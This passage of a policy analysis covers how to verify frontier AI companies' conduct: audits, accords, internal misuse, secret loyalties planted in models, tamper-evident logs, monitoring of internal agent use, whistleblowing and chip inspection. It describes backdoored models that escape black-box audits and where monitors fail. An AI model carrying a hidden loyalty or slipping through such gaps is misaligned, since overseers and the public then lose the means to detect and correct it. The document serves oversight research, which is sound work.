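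The argument from limited ability is sounder, but it may not last. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based this on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees, and warned that progress on messier tasks might be slower. If the estimate is roughly right, a conclusion that rests on what the July models could not do will soon need replacing.

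Anthropic gave METR far more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, supplying extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. The two reviews cover different risks, so nobody can tell how much the extra access affected METR's conclusions.

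Reviews like these can also improve a company's work before anything goes wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes by Anthropic to the public report.

METR was judging whether Anthropic's argument about risk was sound, not searching for violations. The October review would not have covered an employee secretly misusing a model unless Anthropic already knew about the misuse and had documented it.

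### What the law requires

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If auditors only check whether companies follow their own frameworks, the audits will be compliance reviews, which are weak because a vague promise is easy to keep. A company that skips its audit would at least be easy to catch.

Two Californian bills from 2025 address who gets to be an auditor. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and it offered developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits over injuries and damage. This protection would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but a mistaken certificate would then weaken liability as well as mislead the public. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register of them and take reports of misconduct.

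Federal law could displace some of these state rules. One proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes a leaked draft bill by Anthropic as a variation on that act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He objects to how much state law the draft would have overridden. If Congress passed a similar bill without its own audit requirement, the Illinois requirement might be overridden before any audits began.

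The federal government currently relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to have technical controls on its models, an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator that each check whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the external reviewer.

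This design is sensible for rare violations because every layer above the first concerns whether the controls work. The accord originally had no timetable. The companies agreed on one with the administration in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
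| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee that checks compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract for a few weeks of model testing, because the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also sets no penalty for breaking the promise. The main pressures to comply are public embarrassment and the possibility that Congress or the states will impose stricter rules. Those pressures may be enough to get companies to hire auditors, since anyone can see whether a company has one, but they will do less to get auditors access to the parts of the company that matter.

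### Independence and payment

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditing firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. If reporting a serious violation carries a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, reporting it costs the firm an average of $5 million. Suppose also that if the firm keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody else exposes the violation. By the same *g/p* formula as for developers, the firm would have to lose $100 million on exposure ($5 million divided by 0.05) before keeping quiet stopped being profitable, and a small auditing firm may not be worth that much.

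The obvious remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors, and they require independent payment at AAL-3. If all developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the auditors, an auditor that reported a violation would lose very little. For the lower levels, they suggest milder measures: disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

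METR has already dealt with part of this problem by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its assessments, though Chan and Huamani note that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use). But an auditor can depend on a company without being paid by it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants.

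Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to enter the building comes close to depending on it operationally. Gyges is right about that, and donations cannot remove this dependence. A law could do so by giving auditors a right of access that the company cannot revoke, though social ties between auditors and the company would be harder to remove by law.

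Gyges seems too suspicious of the arrangement. METR has published findings that were plainly unwelcome to Anthropic, including the one about its misalignment methods, when Anthropic could have vetoed them. That is some evidence of independence, although it can't show what METR would do if it found something that threatened Anthropic's survival.

### Too few auditors

Strict independence rules make it harder to find qualified auditors, because the people who understand frontier models best have mostly worked at the companies that build them or know people who do. If the rules excluded everyone with such ties, the remaining auditors might be honest but lack the expertise to notice when a company misleads them.

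Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed this as a real step but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and predicted that they would spend most of their time just keeping up. If each of the six properly examined two computing jobs a day for 220 days a year, together they would examine 2,640, about a quarter of the hypothetical company's total, and have no time for anything else.

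Other security specialists quoted on the same page were more enthusiastic, and one called it the best news he had seen all week. Six people can do a lot if they concentrate on the controls. But all six companies in the White House accord need an auditor by the end of December, and the same small group of experts cannot audit them all at once.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should hire subcontractors for specialised subjects such as biology and security, and that the field should set up an accreditation scheme. They also want a non-profit body, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation, to audit the auditors. Anthropic has started to divide up the work, with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August report. All this will help, but training auditors takes time, and quickly accrediting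 many weak auditors would be worse than having a few good ones.

### What auditors may publish

An auditor often needs to see what a company most wants to keep secret. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Some of that fear is reasonable, since details of a model's weaknesses could help criminals and details of its training could help competitors.

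Anthropic has since settled on three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they can challenge these in public. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Excluding privileged material could matter a good deal if a company is concealing something, because companies usually involve their lawyers when something has gone badly wrong.

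Redactions can remove the most important evidence. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration in Anthropic's research, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as stating that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In the October review, the examples missing from the public version counted against the company, so someone who read only that version would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did.

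The best available remedy is to give some people more of the information than others. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on its access and any redactions. Its right to announce that something important is missing is valuable because it gives a company some reason not to hide it. But the public still has to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

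### False assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. Investors, regulators and a company's own board may take "audited" to mean "safe", even when the auditors spent three weeks with one model. A company planning a covert violation would especially welcome an audit that could not detect it.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks some of the enthusiasm for audits is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. By contrast, an accountant can check whether a company has the cash it reports because everyone agrees on how to count cash. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught their models to do well on those tests.

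This objection is strong against audits that judge whether a model is safe, but weaker against audits that check whether a company followed rules. Auditors can already investigate whether the company obtained approval before starting a training run, or whether a test took place on the recorded date, and these questions have definite answers. Cotra herself regards verification as a valuable role for outsiders. She proposes making the evidence about risk public, so that other researchers can argue over it and standards can develop, instead of asking everyone to trust an expert opinion formed in private.

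Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its assurance level and its assumptions, and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For the hypothetical company, a useful report might state that the approval software blocked all 59 test jobs in March, that two executives could override it, and that the auditors had seen no records from one of the company's data centres. If the company replaced the software in April, the finding about the 59 jobs would lapse. A reader who remembered only that the company had passed would then be relying on a control that no longer existed.

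## Covert misuse inside the company and how it comes to light

In covert misuse, insiders or a government partner use or alter a lawful model for a hidden purpose. This is especially hard for the company's own oversight to catch, because an executive who can override the company's approval software can also commit the violation it is meant to prevent.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rate employees as moderately likely to tamper with a model and single out executives for scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might expose them. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior engineers, who handle training data and models directly and attract less attention than a chief executive would.

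### Two cases and the evidence they leave

Suppose an executive and one engineer spend a month using an unreleased model to break into a rival's computers, and the company has no log of what they asked it. This is the *unlogged use* case. The misuse doesn't change the model, and it stops after that month.

The other case is a *secret loyalty*. An engineer alters the training of the company's next model so that it favours the chief executive's interests whenever they are at stake, and millions of people then use it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a model already in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this may not have been intentional.

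Outside tests of a model's answers have so far been poor at detecting narrow hidden loyalties, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Most of the evidence therefore has to come from inside the company, where the people responsible for the misuse may have access to it.

| Evidence | Unlogged use | Secret loyalty | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | The examples that taught the loyalty | Staff who manage the datasets |
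| Access logs | Perhaps a record of who copied or opened the model | Who changed the data and who started the training job | Administrators of the logs, and executives who give them orders |
| Computing records | Chips busy with work that matches no approved job | A short training job | Staff who run the computing clusters |
| Witnesses | Whoever set up the copy or saw the results | Engineers who made or reviewed the change | Managers, who can dismiss or pay them |
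| The model | None | The loyalty itself, for as long as the model exists | Anyone able to retrain or delete it |

Computing records have to be very accurate to help, even though they seem the hardest of these to fake. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company can match 99.5 per cent of those hours to approved jobs, the remaining 36,000 are equivalent to 50 chips running all month. An unlogged copy of a model on eight chips would use 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08 per cent of the total, which is easily lost among the unmatched hours. If the chips were at a site the company had never declared, their use would not appear in the records at all.

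### Records of how a model was made

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record a model's whole history so that nobody can swap or alter the model unnoticed.

1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the data and settings it has used since the previous copy.
2. Software computes a fingerprint of each copy, called a hash. Changing anything in the copy changes the hash.
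3. Someone outside the training team signs the hashes and stores them.
4. Before release, and regularly afterwards, a checker compares the hash of the model in use with the hash of the one the company approved.

Comparing hashes will show whether somebody has replaced the approved model with an altered one, but it won't detect a loyalty that the engineer planted before the company approved the model. In that case, someone has to search the saved training data for the examples that taught the model this loyalty.

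*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that checks of the training data reliably identified the tampered examples, and it recommends these checks as a primary line of defence. Banerjee and Aarne are less hopeful, because other experiments have produced tampered data that passed the filters even when the filters had exact instructions on what to look for. The experiments used different kinds of tampering, so both views can be right. A company that keeps its training data can search it again when better methods exist.

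A complete record of a model's training would be enormous. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes. Saving it at every one of 100,000 training steps would take a million terabytes, while saving it every thousand steps would take only 1,000. With the smaller record, an inspector could see the model before and after each thousand steps, but not the changes in between. Repeating the training to check those steps is difficult because two runs with the same data rarely produce exactly the same model.

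This works only if whoever recorded the data was honest at the time and whoever holds the approved hashes is honest later. A chief executive who controls both people can produce a history that shows no flaws but is for the wrong model.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old entry without leaving a sign. A common method is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes Tuesday's record of who opened the model, Wednesday's entry and every later one no longer fit. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that physically prevents data from being overwritten.

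Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and rebuild the log from that point on, so a copy, or at least the latest hash, needs to be kept where that person cannot reach it, perhaps with an outside auditor or a board member. The log is then reliable as long as at least one holder of a copy is honest.

A tamper-evident log could be very useful in the case of the secret loyalty, because it would preserve a record of who changed the dataset and when, even if nobody looked for a year. It helps much less with the unlogged use, because it protects existing entries but cannot show that an entry was never made. To prevent unlogged use, the company would have to ensure that nobody can run the model except through software that writes to the log first, and it would then have to rely on the honesty of the people who maintain that software.

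### Approval by more than one person

Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to approve the release of a model, any change to its training data, and any update to the software that filters that data. An engineer with a secret loyalty would then need accomplices, or colleagues who approve requests without checking them.

Suppose a change needs two approvals besides the engineer's own, and one colleague in ten would go along with a forbidden one. If the company's software picks the two approvers at random, the chance that both agree is 0.1², or 1 per cent. If the engineer can choose them from 20 eligible colleagues, all that matters is whether at least two of the 20 are willing, and the chance of that is about 61 per cent. The rule requires the same number of signatures in both cases, so its value depends mostly on who picks the approvers. (An engineer who has to ask around also risks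 asking someone who reports it.)

Many approvers who would never join a conspiracy will still sign things they have not read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, warns that AI agents produce so much work that reviewers must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more agents. It suggests measuring rubber-stamping by slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the queue and counting how many the human reviewers reject. If they reject only two of 20, their approval is mostly a formality.

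Separation of duties goes further by giving the steps to different people. One team proposes a change to the training data, another approves it, a third keeps the logs, and none of them can do another's job. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing even the data filters between teams, so that no insider understands all of them. They admit that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few researchers who do see the whole. It also leaves fewer people who know enough to recognise a violation, which is a problem if the company relies on them to report one.

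Both measures assume that at least one person with a veto is honest and free to use it. Two approvers from other departments can more easily refuse a junior engineer than a chief executive who sets their pay. For requests from executives, at least one approver would have to be someone they cannot dismiss.

### Monitoring internal use

The post *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends that companies at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of trouble, and follow up on what they find. As models become more capable, it recommends adding controls that can interrupt the most urgent cases as they happen.

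The largest developers now do much of this, although mainly to catch misbehaving AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at a time in August 2026. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those flagged.

If every flagged transcript were equally likely to reach a person, each would have a one in 2,000 chance. In practice, AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so a serious one should have a much better chance, but it is unclear how much better because Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security does something similar when it projects images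 of fictitious weapons onto its X-ray screens.

Speed is also a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, reviewers would need 100 weeks to read them at Anthropic's usual pace, though they would presumably work faster.

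Coverage also has gaps. Anthropic's figures cover its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors most, but not all, of the settings in which its models run. Better analysis of the logs would not find use that was never logged. Monitoring also depends on the people who operate the monitor not being the ones misusing the model, and on reviewers being able to report what they find to someone other than the person responsible.

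### California's summaries of internal risk

California is unusual in requiring developers to tell the government about models they have not released. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The developer's published framework must also describe how it prevents anyone inside or outside the company from modifying unreleased models without authorisation.

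The public does not see the summaries, and within the Office of Emergency Services only staff with a specific need to know may read them. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, earlier versions would have required developers to publish these assessments, but amendments made them confidential.

The summary is useful for risks the company knows about, but much less useful for covert misuse, because its writers know only what the company's own oversight has found. If the executive behind the unlogged use has hidden it from the safety team, the team will send California officials an honest summary that omits it. If the executive writes the summary, it may be false. That would also be a violation, but no easier to detect than the misuse.

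The summaries may help indirectly. To prepare them, someone in the company has to ask about internal use several times a year, and each summary is a written record that an employee who knows it is wrong can contradict.

### When the government has the loyalty to hide

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company need not assess them under the California law. This matters if the federal government is behind a model's hidden purpose. For example, a president's staff might ask a developer for a model that secretly protects the president's interests when other officials use it.

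The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that no existing evaluator is well placed to catch secret loyalties in AI models. Every institution now able to test frontier models for the government belongs to the executive branch. That branch also grants export licences for chips, enforces competition law and buys the models. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. The executive branch has good reason to look for a loyalty to China or to a company's chief executive, but much less reason to look for a loyalty to itself. A developer might even build in such a loyalty without being asked, because it anticipates what its most important customer would like.

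The think tank wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the president's control, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and report to Congress. Developers might welcome this, because a company that expected independent tests could truthfully tell an official that someone would discover a planted loyalty.

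That reply is only truthful if the tests are good enough, and for that the evaluator would need the training records as well as the model's answers. Congress may also be reluctant to investigate a president of its own majority's party. Banerjee and Aarne mention a simpler precaution, which is for the government to buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. This helps against a loyalty planted at one company, but an administration with influence over all of the developers could ask each to plant the same loyalty.

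### Legal protection for people who report

Records and approvals fail when the people in charge of them are dishonest, but an employee who knows what happened can still tell someone. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

Speaking up can cost employees a lot of money. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were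 not yet illegal.

SB 53 partly fills this gap. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that covered employees can sue and seek an injunction themselves, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the act.

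The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices strange examples while preparing training data may not be covered. The same round of amendments that made the internal assessments confidential also removed protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objections to this narrowing. California's general law still protects any employee who reports a violation of law, but it may be hard to identify a statute that a secret loyalty violates if it has not yet harmed anyone.

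Other governments are adding reporting channels. New York's Attorney General has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes. Connecticut has passed a law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

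The right to sue after being fired gives employees limited protection, because they have to show why the company acted. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, and that other employees form their own view of why she was dismissed.

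### Paying for reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people who volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). By the end of the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. It awarded a further $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 fiscal year and, according to Whistleblower Network News, more than $88 million to 25 people in the 2026 fiscal year by August.

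Scher recommends this programme as a model for AI. Some of its rules suit covert misuse well. The SEC can reduce an award if the person waited too long to report, as it did eight times in 2025, which gives people a reason to report early. It can also pay people who took part in the wrongdoing, though usually less. This matters for a secret loyalty, because nearly everyone who knows about it will have helped to create it.

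The percentage is a worse fit. A fine under SB 53 cannot exceed $1 million per violation, so a single violation would never pass the SEC's threshold and the informant would get nothing. To replace the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, a 30 per cent award would require sanctions of about $6.7 million. But an EU fine of €900 million would bring the informant at least €90 million. The award also depends on what the government collects after the violation, although the most valuable report is one that stops the violation before anybody is harmed. A fixed reward for information that lets the authorities intervene would make more sense.

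Rewards also attract poor reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, of which 12,000 came from two people. Even excluding those 12,000, it received more than 300 tips for each person it paid that year, although most of the payments were for older tips. An AI regulator with few staff could easily miss an important tip among so many.

### How the chance of a report grows with the number who know

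If *n* people know about a violation, and each has an independent chance *r* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, as with repeated inspections. Here *n* excludes the people who ordered the violation, since they are unlikely to report themselves.

| People who know | *r* = 0.1% | *r* = 1% | *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
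| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In this model, large conspiracies rarely stay secret for long. If 100 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of speaking up each year, the violation has a 37 per cent chance of staying secret for one year and less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret for five. Better protection and larger rewards for whistleblowers raise *r*, which helps most with medium-sized groups. For ten people, raising *r* from 1 to 5 per cent increases the chance of a report within a year from 10 to 40 per cent.

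The model has the same weakness as a set of checks that can all fail for one reason. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared cause or fear keeps the whole group silent, the chance of a report cannot exceed 50 per cent, however large the group is.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme was a very large test of this model. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons, which took effect in 1975, while secretly expanding its programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran much of the work. Ken Alibek, one of its former deputy heads, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that some 60,000 people worked on the programme at its height. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions and fragments of evidence, but no senior insider described the programme to them until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad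 institute, defected to Britain in October 1989.

Suppose only one worker in ten understood what the programme was for. Then 6,000 people knew about it for 14 years, or 84,000 person-years. An *r* of 1 per cent a year would predict about 840 reports, and the chance of even one year without a report would be practically zero. One revealing report in 84,000 person-years implies an *r* of about 0.001 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.006 per cent. Even if the West had received ten such reports and kept nine secret, an *r* of 1 per cent would predict more than 80 times as many as it received.

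The programme kept *r* low partly by dividing up the work and giving many of its staff cover stories about vaccines or defence, so my figure of one in ten may be too high.

 

Staff who did understand the work were watched by the KGB, could rarely travel, and had nobody they could safely tell. Many also thought the work was justified. Alibek writes that he believed the United States had a similar programme until he visited American sites in December 1991. These pressures acted on everyone at once, so adding another thousand people did very little to raise the chance that someone would reveal the work.

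Physical evidence did not settle the matter either. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Fifteen years later, in 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Pasechnik's report did not end the programme at once, and President Yeltsin did not admit the violation until 1992.

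An AI company in California is much more open. Its employees can resign, fly abroad, call a journalist or join a competitor, and in 2024, 13 people from two companies signed a critical letter. Their *r* is surely far higher than 0.001 per cent. But a secret government project, with security clearances, divided tasks and a belief that China is doing the same, would recreate several of the Soviet conditions. Scher's suggestions for international agreements address some of these conditions. Countries could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and leaders could announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. There is an American precedent for this from 1973, when the director of the CIA ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

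### Small groups and automated staff

The unlogged use needs only two people. If one of them is the executive who ordered it, only the engineer might report it, so *n* is 1, and the executive will have picked an engineer who seems unlikely to talk. Even at the generous rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of a report during the month of misuse is about 0.4 per cent. The secret loyalty takes more work but may also need only a few people, and whistleblower laws can do little if none of them would consider reporting it.

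AI agents make small groups more capable. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adopts, and that the share of its research work led by AI rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Suppose planting a secret loyalty once took 20 people besides the person who ordered it, each with a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a year. The chance that at least one of them would report it that year would be 64 per cent. That chance falls to 14 per cent if agents replace all but three of them, and to zero if the person who ordered it needs only agents.

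An AI agent asked to help with covert misuse could in principle report it. A developer might train its models to refuse such work or to alert the board, and that would be worth doing. But the people who control the training can change it, and a model that already has a secret loyalty can't be relied on to report it.

AI agents leave better records than people. Two engineers can agree on a plan over lunch without writing anything down, but an agent has to receive its instructions in writing, and a complete log would preserve every step it took. As companies replace staff with agents, evidence of covert misuse will therefore come more from logs and less from people's memories, so it will matter more who keeps the logs.

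Scher also suggests requiring several independent employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, to state periodically that no forbidden research is under way. He describes this as cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. With a staff of thousands, the statements have some value because at least one signatory might have heard about such research. But if the chief executive is the only human who knows about it, all the signatories could unknowingly sign a false statement.

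## Checking how AI chips are used and finding hidden ones

Computing hardware has become the preferred target for verification because outsiders can count a company's chips, meter their electricity and trace who bought them. A company has less control over this evidence than over its logs or the testimony of witnesses it can pressure.

A run of 10²⁶ operations that takes 30,000 chips three months uses about 30 megawatts of power. The chips come from very few firms. According to Koopmanschap and Barten in *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Baker and colleagues argue that chips are easier for an inspector to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space.

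Chips are much better evidence of training than of use. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the best openly available models fit in about a terabyte. Once a forbidden model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips, and they would struggle to prove that every copy was gone. Barnett concludes that it is far easier to prevent the training than to control the model afterward.

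The basic measurement is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider can work out how much computation a customer has used:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

At 40 per cent utilisation, 30,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each need about three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A provider that assumed 20 per cent utilisation would record only half the true total. A customer may also rent from several providers at once, so the providers would need to share their figures.

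### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues would require owners of large computing clusters to declare confidentially which chips they have and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things.

| What inspectors must establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The declared work took place as described | A company reports a weather simulation but trains a model |
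| The declared work was permitted | A company openly reports a training run that lacked approval |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | A declared data centre also hosts an unreported run |
| No other large collection of chips exists | A data centre is missing from the declarations |

A violator will choose whichever of these kinds of violation is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the system would have about a 30 per cent chance of catching someone able to build a hidden data centre.

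Few companies are likely to be able to hide a data centre. A Californian developer with a secret one would have to hide the chip purchases, the power contract and the building from its own accountants and investors. For existing laws, an unreported training run in a known data centre is a more realistic worry. Hidden data centres matter most for agreements between governments, because governments have military sites and can order people to keep quiet.

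### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme for checking how AI chips are used, and much later work builds on it. (Chinchilla is a language model.)

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves the part of the model then in the chip's memory and logs a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at intervals.
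3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the logged hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run it came from.
5. Inspectors choose short stretches of that run, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results come out close to the saved copies.

Each snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different run would almost certainly not produce the same ones. A genuine transcript therefore shows how long the run was and what data it used, and inspectors can check both against the rules.

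The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the run. Suppose a forbidden run uses a share *x* of a developer's chips, each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, and inspectors come every *T* days. A randomly chosen chip then reveals the run with probability *x*(1 − e^(−*fT*)). To have a probability *p* of catching the run, inspectors need to check *n* chips on each visit, where

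*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *x*(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day interval, so a chip has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one. If the run uses 30,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, inspectors need to check only seven chips for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If the run uses only 30 chips, they need to check about 8,100 for the same chance.

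Sampling chips works much better than sampling jobs. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding one forbidden job among 10,000, inspectors sampling jobs would have to examine 9,000, however large the forbidden one was. But a large job runs on thousands of chips, and inspecting any one of them can reveal it. Spreading the job over more months barely helps the developer, because inspectors then have more chances to check each chip. However, a brief adjustment to an existing model may use very few chips, and Shavit's scheme is not designed to detect it.

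Shavit's scheme also guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Inspectors can correct for this by designing inspections to catch runs half as large as the ones they care about, which roughly doubles the number of chips to check.

Shavit also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to check to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, and the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips today. If these are as fast as an H100 on average, the same formula gives about 156,000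 checks a year. The staffing is manageable, but the number of checks grows in proportion to the world's computing power.

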